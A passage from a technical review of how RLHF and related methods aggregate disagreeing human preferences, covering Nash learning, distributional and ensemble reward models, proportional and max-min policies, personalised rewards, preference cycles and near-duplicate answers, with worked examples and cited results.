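Replacing the score with pairwise preferences still treats all annotators as one judge, because P(y≻y'|x) pools their preferences and the equilibrium depends only on the pooled figure. In the running example, the result is A, which 40% of annotators rank last. Without a penalty, the size of the majority does not matter, so the equilibrium would still give A every time if 51% of annotators preferred it to each alternative instead of 60%.

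Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend this outcome as majority rule. They think a Condorcet winner best represents the population, and they find it counterintuitive for an alignment method to pass over one. In the running example, the case for B rests on everyone preferring it to C, an answer that almost nobody wants. Supporters of majority rule can fairly ask why that preference should count against A.

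Always giving A also has a practical advantage. If the system knows nothing about who is asking, 60% of people get their favourite answer. A system that gave A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would match the population, but on average only 52% of people would get their favourite (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The advantage of matching the population is that the same group isn't disappointed every time.

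The analogy with elections is weaker than it looks. An electorate needs majority rule because it has to choose one winner for everybody, but a language model answers each user separately and could give different people different answers. It may also be able to learn about the user from the conversation. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that preferences depend on context beyond the prompt, and list this among the open problems for their approach.

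The equilibrium is robust in one way that reward models are not. Shi and colleagues prove that it finds the Condorcet winner as long as the preference model gets the direction of each majority right. In the running example, the policy would be the same whether the model put A's support against B at 51% or at 90%. The same property makes the policy sensitive to small errors when opinion is closely divided. If the true split is 51–49 and the model predicts 49–51, the policy switches completely from one answer to the other.

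### Can a game match the spread of preferences?

Supporters of Nash learning have often presented it as a way to preserve diversity. Munos and colleagues describe a population whose preferences form a nearly even three-way cycle. A small change in the size of one group makes an RLHF policy switch entirely from one answer to another, while the equilibrium moves only slightly away from equal shares. The equilibrium does behave this way in cycles, but with only two answers it also switches abruptly when support for one of them passes 50%.

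*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium mixes more than one answer if and only if there is no Condorcet winner, in which case it mixes at least three. The paper also shows that if a fixed number of annotators rank the answers at random, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of answers grows, even when some rankings are moderately more likely than others. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without an extra term to encourage variety. This conclusion depends on rankings being close to random. In the running example, everyone agrees that B is better than C, and that kind of agreement makes cycles less likely.

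A mixture can also misrepresent the population. Suppose the three groups in the cycle make up 45%, 30% and 25% instead of a third each. Pásztor and colleagues give a formula in which each equilibrium share is one minus twice the size of one of the other groups.

| Answer | People who rank it first | Share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 40% |

C, the smallest group's favourite, appears four times as often as B, the favourite of the next smallest group. The equilibrium shares make the mixture unbeatable, and they needn't reflect how many people want each answer. C appears often because it beats A, the most popular answer, and B appears rarely because A beats it by a wide margin.

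Changing the payoff doesn't fix this. Shi and colleagues prove that if the payoff for a pair of answers is a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities, no choice of function makes the target the only equilibrium in every case. This ratio can be calculated from the preference probability when the Bradley-Terry model holds and the target gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to its score. A payoff that also uses the total number of possible answers can work, but for a language model that number is unknown and enormous. The simpler Bradley-Terry model has the advantage on this one criterion, because when it holds, reward-based training can reach the same target by replacing the KL penalty with the variety term that Xiao and colleagues proposed.

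A target such as "60% A and 40% B" raises another problem, because a preference probability of 0.6 can arise either when each annotator is torn between A and B or when annotators fall into two groups with fixed preferences. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, but only in the second would 40% of people get their least favourite answer every time they asked. Telling the cases apart requires knowing which choices came from the same person.

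## The view that the model should represent the people who disagree

The methods so far all work from pooled preferences, but others try to model the disagreement itself. In the running example, these methods would learn that some people rank A over B over C and others rank B over C over A, but leave open which answer the system should give. The simplest change only the reward model's output, while the most ambitious fit a reward function for each user.

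### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose as a remedy for hidden context, is the approach closest to an ordinary reward model. The model gives each answer a probability distribution over scores instead of a single score. It predicts a choice between two answers by drawing one score from each answer's distribution and picking the answer with the higher score.

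In the mean-variance version, an answer's scores follow a normal distribution with average μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). This gives

P(y≻y') = Φ((μ(y) − μ(y')) / √(s(y)² + s(y')²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the same probit curve as in Thurstone's model. In the categorical version, the possible scores are evenly spaced levels u₁ < u₂ < … < u_n, and the network outputs the probability p_i(y) of each level:

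P(y≻y') = Σ_i Σ_j p_i(y)·p_j(y')·w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 if u_i is above u_j, one half if they are equal, and 0 otherwise. Both versions train on the loss −log P(chosen≻rejected). The spread represents disagreement, not a shortage of data, so it remains even with unlimited comparisons.

Both versions can fit the running example. With four levels from 1 to 4, the categorical version can always give B a 3 and C a 2, and give A a 4 with probability 60% and a 1 with probability 40%. This reproduces all three preference probabilities exactly. The mean-variance version can match them as closely as desired. For example, it comes close if A has an average of 26 and a standard deviation of 100, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.2.

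These two fits give the highest average score to different answers. In the categorical fit it goes to B, with 3 against 2.8 for A, and in the normal fit it goes to A. The comparisons can't determine which answer should have the higher average, because they show how often A beats B but not by how much. In the mean-variance version, the majority's choice always has the higher average, because a normal curve is symmetric. In the categorical version, the result can depend on how many levels the developer allows.

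The spread is more informative than the average here because it shows in both fits that A is the contested answer. A cautious developer can rate each answer by a low percentile of its scores. At the 1st percentile, B ranks first and A ranks last in both fits.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, with the trick prompts they had used to test ordinary reward models.

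| Reward model, trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-variance, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when judged by their average scores. The improvement came entirely from using the low percentile, which penalises an answer that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. This nearly gives objectors a veto. In the categorical fit of the running example, A would still come last if only 2% of annotators objected to it. A veto makes sense for dangerous requests but is harder to defend for matters of taste.

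The same models can also detect hidden context that nobody recorded. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer. With the mean-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² is lowest on the combined data, but the levels differ so much between versions that r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring how divided any one of them is.

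In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons alone don't determine the normal distributions. Doubling every average and standard deviation, or adding a constant to every average, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Neither change affects which answer ranks first, but because the scale is arbitrary, a standard deviation of 2 means nothing by itself.

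Their solution is to add two coarse quality labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar τ₁ and a high bar τ₂. Suppose an answer clears the bars with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and write z₁ and z₂ for the points where the normal curve Φ reaches those values. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With bars at 0 and 1, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2, so people disagree about it more.

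Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets with split votes. However, they took their quality labels from existing reward models and AI judges, giving each answer one score and using two thresholds to divide the scores into three groups. These labels reflect how a single judge's scores vary across similar answers, which may be quite different from how much people disagree about one answer.

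### A few reward functions that vote

A separate distribution for each answer doesn't record whether the people who dislike one answer are the same people who like another. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead fit a small ensemble of reward functions and treat them as weighted voters. The ensemble is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

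In the running example, two reward functions together reproduce the annotators' vote shares. One has a weight of 0.6 and scores A above B above C. The other has a weight of 0.4 and scores B above C above A. With these weights, A gets 60% of the vote against B and 60% against C, and B gets 100% against C.

No other mixture of strict rankings works. Everyone prefers B to C, which leaves only the rankings A-B-C, B-A-C and B-C-A. Only the first has A above B, so its weight must be 0.6. The first two both have A above C, and their weights must also add up to 0.6, so B-A-C has weight 0 and B-C-A has the remaining 0.4. In this case we can recover both rankings from the pooled votes without knowing who cast each vote, but we can't tell whether each person sticks to one ranking or switches between them.

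Pooled votes often reveal less about the groups that cast them. Suppose half of one population ranks A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, while a second population is evenly split between B-A-C and C-A-B. Every preference probability is 50% in both, although the first population's favourites are A and C and the second's are B and C. Halpern and colleagues accept that the true groups can't be recovered from such data and settle for any calibrated ensemble. An ensemble fitted to the first population could therefore consist of the second population's rankings, which nobody in the first population holds.

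A calibrated ensemble can be small. An ensemble of k randomly chosen annotators' reward functions works like an opinion poll, with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical error is no more than 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general unless P equals NP, even for a single prompt with every preference probability known. In practice, they add one reward function at a time, training each on the error that the others leave.

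In their experiments, these ensembles had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward function. The comparison favors the ensembles, because it treats a single function as giving all its weight to one answer in each pair. Scored this way, the best single ranking in the running example has an average squared error of 0.107, while the probabilities from the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit have an error of about 0.03.

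Halpern and colleagues also worry that an ensemble might include extreme viewpoints. They measure how often each function disagrees with a random annotator and show that developers can remove the functions that disagree most often with only a limited effect on the ensemble. For example, in a perfectly calibrated ensemble, functions that disagree more than five times as often as the best possible function have at most a quarter of the total weight. But this test can't distinguish extreme views from minority views. If 10% of people disagree with everyone else on every pair, the function that represents them disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's function, so the test would remove it.

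Developers can train one policy for each reward function and then choose how to use them. If the system picks a policy at random in proportion to its weight, it gives A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never. Xiao and colleagues proposed this target, which Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these comparisons couldn't reach. Halpern and colleagues recommend random selection mainly for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself. For advice, the system could show both answers or combine them into one. It could also pick the policy that matches a preference the user has stated, which would give everybody in the example their favourite.

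### Influence in proportion to numbers

It is possible to aim for the same 60–40 split without fitting an ensemble. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from the fact that people who rank an answer first prefer it to every alternative. Their share of the population can't be larger than the answer's worst result in any pairwise vote. Call this upper limit u(y). The policy then gives each answer in proportion to its limit:

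π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z).

In the running example, the worst results are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. These limits add up to 100%, so the policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. In the uneven cycle, groups of 45%, 30% and 25% rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The method reproduces those three shares exactly, which the Nash equilibrium does not.

When the limits add up to more than one, the policy is only roughly proportional. It gives each answer with a probability of at least the share of people who rank it first, divided by the sum of the limits. Developers can calculate this guarantee from the votes. For the populations with 50% on every pair, all three limits are 0.5, so the policy gives each answer a third of the time, including the one that is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise votes can always guarantee every answer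 more than 2/M of its share, which is two thirds for three answers and 2% for a hundred.

Paraphrases are a particular problem for language models. Suppose B comes in two wordings and people are evenly split between them. Each wording still wins 40% of comparisons against A and 50% against the other wording, so both have a limit of 0.4. The policy now gives A 43% of the time and some version of B 57% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. To avoid this, developers would have to group answers by meaning before counting.

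Groups gain little by misreporting their rankings under this method, which is an advantage over Borda's rule. In the running example, neither group can raise its favourite's share by lying about the rest of its ranking.

Proportional influence conflicts with majority rule because no method can both follow group sizes and always give the Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise between the two by multiplying each u(y) by e^(c·u(y)). The policy is proportional when c is 0, and raising c to 10 increases A's share in the running example from 60% to 92%.

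Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional policy beat a random film in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for standard RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But it chose every film at least 49% as often as the film's share of first-place rankings, while the other two methods left out some people's favourites altogether. The difference was much smaller when the researchers trained the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on general instructions. For groups that differed in preferred style, the corresponding minimum was 50% with the proportional method and 38% with DPO, and for groups that differed in expertise, it was 14% and 13%. An AI classifier decided which group each answer suited, and the researchers think its errors hid part of the effect.

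### Asking the same person twice

Developers can learn more about disagreement by recording which choices came from the same annotator. Suppose each annotator in the running example compares A with B and then A with C. If annotators belong to two fixed groups, 60% choose A both times and 40% reject it both times, so everyone treats A the same way in both comparisons. If every annotator is torn and picks A at random 60% of the time, only 52% do.

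The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes recent theorems on how much data this takes. With one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two answers can't be distinguished from one split evenly between strong supporters of each. With two comparisons per annotator, it is possible to identify all the types of annotator and how common each type is. The proofs assume that people's rewards depend linearly on known features of the answers and that the types meet some further conditions. In a related model, asking each person for the best of three answers is also enough. This question would separate the two populations with 50% on every pair, because people in one would choose A or C and people in the other would choose B or C.

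An and Du describe methods for training on such data that alternate between estimating which hidden type each annotator belongs to and improving the policy for each type.

A forced choice also hides whether an annotator has any preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between people, ties that annotators had no way to record, or both. A result of 60% for A could mean that 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, or that 20% prefer A and the rest have no preference and choose at random. Collecting more forced choices between the two answers, each from a new annotator, would never distinguish these cases, but adding a "no preference" button would.

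Even a little information about annotators can improve training. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, assume that each type of user follows a Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards. The population's preference probability is then the average of σ(gap) over the types. DPO treats it as σ(average gap), which is a different number when the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues add a correction:

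P(y≻y') ≈ σ(d) + ½·σ''(d)·V,

where d is the average gap between the two answers, V is the variance of the gap across types, and σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic curve. They prove that the usual kinds of estimator can't recover V from anonymous comparisons, but developers can estimate it if each comparison comes with another by the same person.

Their example about summary lengths shows how large the correction is. In it, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones.

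| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, yet users choose them over long ones 50.3% of the time. From the true average gap, DPO's formula would predict 41.7% and the corrected formula 48.9%. The correction removes most of the error, but a policy fitted to the 50.3% with the corrected formula would still slightly favour medium summaries. Shirali and colleagues found that a stronger correction than their theory implies worked better in their experiments.

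Much richer data doesn't solve the problem for methods that train the policy directly. If every type of user labels every pair, a loss function exists that leads to the policy with the highest average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. The researchers prove that no direct loss can both reach that policy and use the remaining pairs. In the running example, all types agree only on B versus C, so the policy would learn nothing about A. To use all the data, developers have to train a separate reward model for each type.

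### Protecting the worst-off group

Once each group has its own reward model, developers still need to combine them into one policy. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains for the group that does worst:

max over π, min over groups g, of E[r_g(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Suppose each group in the running example gives its favourite answer a reward of 1, its second choice 0.5 and its last choice 0. Without a KL penalty, the best policy produces A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, and each group receives an average reward of 0.67. This policy does not depend on the sizes of the groups, so it would be the same if only 1% of people objected to A.

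Shirali and colleagues object that this result depends on an arbitrary choice. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the group's choices, so the data can't determine the constant. But if we add 1 to all the majority's rewards, the minority is always worse off and the policy always gives B. If we add 1 to the minority's rewards instead, the policy always gives A. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and recommend the average across users.

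In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) defend comparisons between groups by arguing that a restricted family of reward functions fixes the constant. This makes the calculation well defined, but the constant comes from the developer's choice of model and needn't reflect how well off either group is.

One concern is that MaxMin-RLHF works badly for the small minorities it should protect. It trains a separate reward model for each group using only that group's comparisons, and the model's error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a group supplies 1% of the data, its reward model therefore has about ten times the error it would have if the group had supplied all the data. In a test with film reviews, the minority's results came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the data.

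SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's data to learn a small set of shared components, such as brevity or correctness, and gives each group its own weights on them. A small group's comparisons then determine only a few weights instead of a whole reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted mostly positive ones that were also short. In the maths task, the majority wanted brief and correct answers, while the minority wanted correct answers that taught through guiding questions. The table shows the trained policy's average score by the minority's standards.

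| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing components between the groups' models helps most when the minority is small. In the maths task, separate models did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own and shared components restrict what each group's model can express. The two groups also had a common goal in both tasks, which suited the method. It might help less when groups share no goals.

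### A reward function for each person

The same idea extends to individuals. No single user provides enough comparisons to train a whole reward model, so methods for personal rewards learn most of the model from everyone and only a few numbers from each user. In variational preference learning, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, a network summarises some of a user's past choices as a short list of hidden numbers. The reward model takes these numbers as input along with the prompt and the answer.

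LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, uses a simpler formula. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes it as a set of K shared reward functions v₁ to v_K, with a personal list of weights for each user n:

r_n(x,y) = w_n1·v₁(x,y) + … + w_nK·v_K(x,y).

Training fits the shared functions and all the weights together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons labelled with the annotator's identity. To add a new user, developers keep the shared functions fixed and fit only that user's K weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which about ten comparisons were enough.

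For the running example, let v₁ give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and let v₂ give them 0, 2 and 1. People in the majority put all their weight on v₁, and people in the minority put all theirs on v₂. A person who weights the two equally would rank B first, then A, then C, an order that neither group holds. But if weights can't be negative, as in the original LoRe, the model can't represent a user who prefers C to B, because both shared functions rank B higher. Freedman allows negative weights for this reason. Even then, the shared functions can only capture differences that appeared among the original annotators, so a new kind of disagreement would require retraining the functions.

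When a single answer has to serve everyone, Freedman uses the personal reward models as a jury. The language model writes several candidate answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule determines the winner. With six jurors from the majority and four from the minority, B wins under Borda's rule by 14 points to 12. A wins under plurality voting, Copeland's rule and instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest answer in each round. So even a perfect model of every person doesn't settle the original question. But developers now have to choose the voting rule explicitly, and outsiders can inspect their choice. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result, and language models produce many near-copies. In a test with simulated jurors representing moral outlooks of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, the voting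 rule and the makeup of the jury could each substantially change the outcome.

If the system knows who is asking, it can give each person the answer they would prefer instead of taking a vote. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that this could narrow what people see and reinforce the views they already hold. The earlier paper on calibrated ensembles gives this as one reason to keep the number of reward functions small. A small ensemble only partly prevents the problem, because a user who is always matched with the same policy still sees a single viewpoint. Shirali and colleagues think one policy for everyone may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. On the divisive question in the running example, a fully personalised system would always give 60% of people the firm verdict they want and never show them the considerations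 on the other side.

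## Whether human judgments fit a single fixed score

Giving up the single score makes sense only if people's choices break the pattern it requires. Their choices can form cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They can also change with the context, such as which other answers were offered or how the developer worded the question.

### Cycles within one person and cycles from pooling

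One person can have cyclic preferences. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. When the chances were close, participants tended to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. But when the gambles were at opposite ends of the range and the difference was obvious, many took the better chance, which completed the cycle. Tversky had selected these participants because they showed signs of the pattern in an earlier session, so his experiment shows that such cycles happen, but not how common they are. An annotator could form a similar cycle by choosing the clearer answer when two answers are close in accuracy and the more accurate one when the difference is large.

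Pooling annotators' judgments can produce a cycle even if each annotator is consistent, as when three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A separate reward function for each group would fit those judgments exactly, but grouping annotators would not remove a cycle in one person's own choices. The General Preference Model's perfect results on cyclic data don't show how common either kind of cycle is, because its developers constructed the cycles in that data.

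### How likely cycles become as answers multiply

Liu and colleagues prove that a reward model can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Matching the majority's choices is a weaker requirement than matching the preference probabilities. In the running example, scores that rank A over B over C agree with every majority, even though no Bradley-Terry scores give the right percentages.

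To work out how often cycles arise, they assume that each answer has a fixed weight and that each annotator ranks the answers from the top down, picking each next answer with probability proportional to its weight. With three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. With three annotators and n answers, it shrinks like 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many answers make a winner about ten times less likely.

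The chance of a cycle depends heavily on the weights. With three annotators and equal weights, any three answers have a 1 in 18 (5.6%) chance of forming a cycle. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, so six or seven of those sets will be cyclic on average. If three answers instead have weights of 9, 3 and 1, annotators prefer the first to the second 75% of the time, and the second to the third 75% of the time. The chance of a cycle then drops to 0.8%. The theorem still applies if all the weights stay within a fixed range, but it takes more answers for cycles to become likely.

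These cycles come from asking too few people. When annotators build rankings in this way, the chance that one of them puts y above y' is w(y)/(w(y) + w(y')), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score of log w. A single score therefore fits the population perfectly, even though a small panel's majority votes can form a cycle. If the weights differ, the majority votes converge to the order of the weights as the panel grows, so the cycles are what this report calls estimation error, not misspecification. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart, cites the theorem as showing that cycles become nearly certain as the number of annotators grows, but the theorem requires the number of answers to grow instead.

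The classical assumption is that all rankings are equally likely, which Liu and colleagues call strong and often unrealistic. Their model relaxes it, but its annotators still differ only by chance around one shared set of weights. Real disagreement often has more structure, and some kinds of structure rule out cycles. If a population splits into two camps of unequal size, the larger camp wins every vote, so the majority's preferences are as consistent as that camp's. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that cycles also can't arise if the options lie on one scale, such as from cautious to permissive, and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. Cycles that a larger panel would not remove need at least three different rankings in the population, which usually arise because people give different weight to several qualities.

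### Why a richer representation can expose more conflict

A reward model can only run into a cycle among answers that it can tell apart. Dong and colleagues use this fact to split a reward model's excess loss, which is the loss beyond that of a model that knows every preference probability. Write p for the true preference probability on a pair of answers. Write p̃ for the average of p over all the pairs that look the same to the network. Then

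excess loss = E[KL(p‖p̃)] + E[KL(p̃‖σ(score gap))].

The first term is the embedding loss, the information lost because the network treats different answers as alike. The second is the agreement cost, the part of the remaining preferences that the scores do not fit.

Their example is a cycle of three answers, in which two thirds of people prefer each answer to the next. A network that can't distinguish the first answer from the third has to give them equal scores, so it predicts an even split where the true figure is 33%. A network that distinguishes all three can't fit the preferences either. Each two-thirds majority requires a score gap of log 2, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the gaps between fixed scores always add up to zero around a cycle. In both cases, the best fit predicts 50% for every pair, with an average excess loss of 0.057.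 The richer representation moves this loss from the first term to the second without reducing it.

In the running example, the representation changes the winner as well.

| What the network can tell apart | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from the others, but not B from C | 0.23 | 0 | A |
| All three answers | 0 | 0.11 | B |

If B and C look alike to the network, A beats both by 60% to 40%, and a single score fits those votes perfectly. Once the network can distinguish B from C, the fit must also account for everyone's preference for B over C, which raises B's score above A's. The total loss falls by more than half, but all of the remaining loss comes from conflict that no amount of data can remove.

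The agreement cost does not measure how common Condorcet cycles are. The running example has an agreement cost but no cycle, because the sum around the loop can also differ from zero when preferences don't follow the logistic formula. If 99% instead of 100% of annotators preferred B to C, the sum would be log 99, or 4.6, more than twice the figure for the true cycle. Dong and colleagues prove that strong cycles force the agreement cost up, provided that the scores' predicted probability for a pair is never farther from 50% than p̃. They call this condition mild, but the standard fit to the running example violates it by putting A's support against C at 78% instead of 60%.

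They tested the split on three sets of human preferences: joke ratings (Jester), rankings of sushi types, and judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They described each item with a standard text encoder, varied how many dimensions of the description they kept, and gave one score to each group of items that looked the same. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets, and the same happened with DPO. In the joke and sushi data, each person's choices come from that person's own ratings or ranking, so any cycle must come from pooling different people's choices.

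The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and Dong and colleagues conclude that both very coarse and very rich representations can be suboptimal. But if added dimensions only add detail, a reward model can always ignore them, so adding them can't raise the lowest achievable total loss. A minimum at an intermediate number must then come from limits on the scores or on how they were fitted. In the DPO tests, for example, the researchers held the policy fixed instead of refitting it for each representation. The fact that a richer representation reveals more conflict doesn't justify preferring a coarser one.

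Dong and colleagues also considered repeated training, in which each round shifts the mix of answers towards those that scored well, then refits the representation and the reward. Neither the embedding error nor the share of cycles is guaranteed to fall from round to round, and in a ten-round simulation the total loss grew.

### Inconsistent choices by language models

Language models now supply many of the comparisons used in training, and their consistency is easier to measure than people's. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models judge answers from UltraFeedback. The 8-billion-parameter model made intransitive choices in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so in 7.6%. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, so a modest number of near-ties could account for much of the intransitivity.

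In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise alone could explain such cycles. They showed seven downloadable models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Each model judged each pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the instructions and the items in both orders.

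Chawla and colleagues tested for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They sorted the items by average win rate, took them three at a time, and measured how far, on average, the first item's win rate over the third fell below the higher of the other two win rates. They then subtracted the shortfall that chance would produce if win rates depended only on the gap between the items' averages. When they held the wording and order fixed, the excess typically ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) to 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas). GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

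The measure can also miss failures. The running example would pass, because B has the highest average win rate and beats C every time.

Chawla and colleagues think these inconsistencies arise because a model switches between several internally consistent orderings. They fitted up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores to each model's choices, assuming that the model used each set with a fixed probability and sometimes chose at random. On pairs left out of the fitting, this mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single set of scores in most cases. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

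Switching between orderings can't explain all of the excess shortfall. The fit gave OLMo 3 7B a single ordering on the half-lives, yet its excess there was 7.7 points. Gemma 4 31B also had a single ordering on the car dilemmas, with an excess of 3.3 points. Several orderings also needn't mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B had three or more orderings of cities by population. These seem to reflect confusion about Denver, which is really 19th but came third in two of them and 41st in the main one.

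They fitted the same mixture to human votes on the car dilemmas. An ordering that protected children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the choices. A second, with 26%, roughly reversed these priorities and protected doctors, executives and people who obeyed the crossing signal. The last 15% followed a third ordering. The votes were pooled, so the orderings may belong to different people or to individuals who switch between them.

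### The red bus and the blue bus

Economists have a standard example of how context can defeat a fixed score. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its paint. The commuter will presumably still drive half the time and divide the other half between the buses. But Luce's axiom, from which the logistic model follows, requires the relative chance of driving and taking the red bus to stay the same when the blue bus arrives. All three options must then have a one-third chance, so a coat of paint makes the commuter drive less often. This property of the model is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Arrow's condition often goes by the same name, but it concerns how a group ranks two options, not the chance that one person picks them.)

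Pairwise comparisons can't reveal the problem, because the commuter is indifferent in every pair and three equal scores fit the data perfectly. The problem appears when developers turn the scores into a policy. If they use the variety term that Xiao and colleagues proposed, each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so two wordings of one answer together get twice the probability of an equally good answer with only one wording. A KL penalty avoids this if the starting model already divides its probability sensibly. For example, if the starting model assigns 50% to driving and 25% to each bus, equal scores leave those probabilities unchanged.

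Context can also affect judgments when a judge ranks several answers together. Tripathi and colleagues had the Llama 3 judges rank answers A and B alongside a third answer, then replaced the third with a different one. When the third answer came last in the list, this reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases for the larger model and 10.5% for the smaller one. When it came first, the figures were 13.5% and 17.0%. Some of these reversals may involve close pairs that any small change to the prompt would reverse. Still, the results give developers reason to be careful when splitting rankings of many answers into pairs, because doing so assumes that each pair would have come out the same way on its own.

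### Near-duplicate answers

The fitted scores can depend on which answers are in the pool, even if context never affects an annotator's choice. Language models produce many versions of the same answer that differ only in wording. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call two answers approximate clones if they are close by a chosen distance measure and every annotator values them almost equally. A method is robust to clones if adding one barely changes the other scores and the clone gets nearly the same score as the original. They prove that the standard method of fitting scores is not robust to clones.

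In the running example, B leads only while C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Adding three rewordings of B cuts C's share from a third to a sixth, so B loses its lead to A.

To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give each answer a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to y than to any other candidate. They multiply the loss on each pair by w(y)·w(y'). Near-duplicates then split one region between them, so adding another hardly changes their total weight. If the four wordings of B together have the same weight as A and as C, B leads again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to clones. In a case study using generated answers to one prompt and language models as annotators, adding clones shifted the standard scores far more than the weighted ones.

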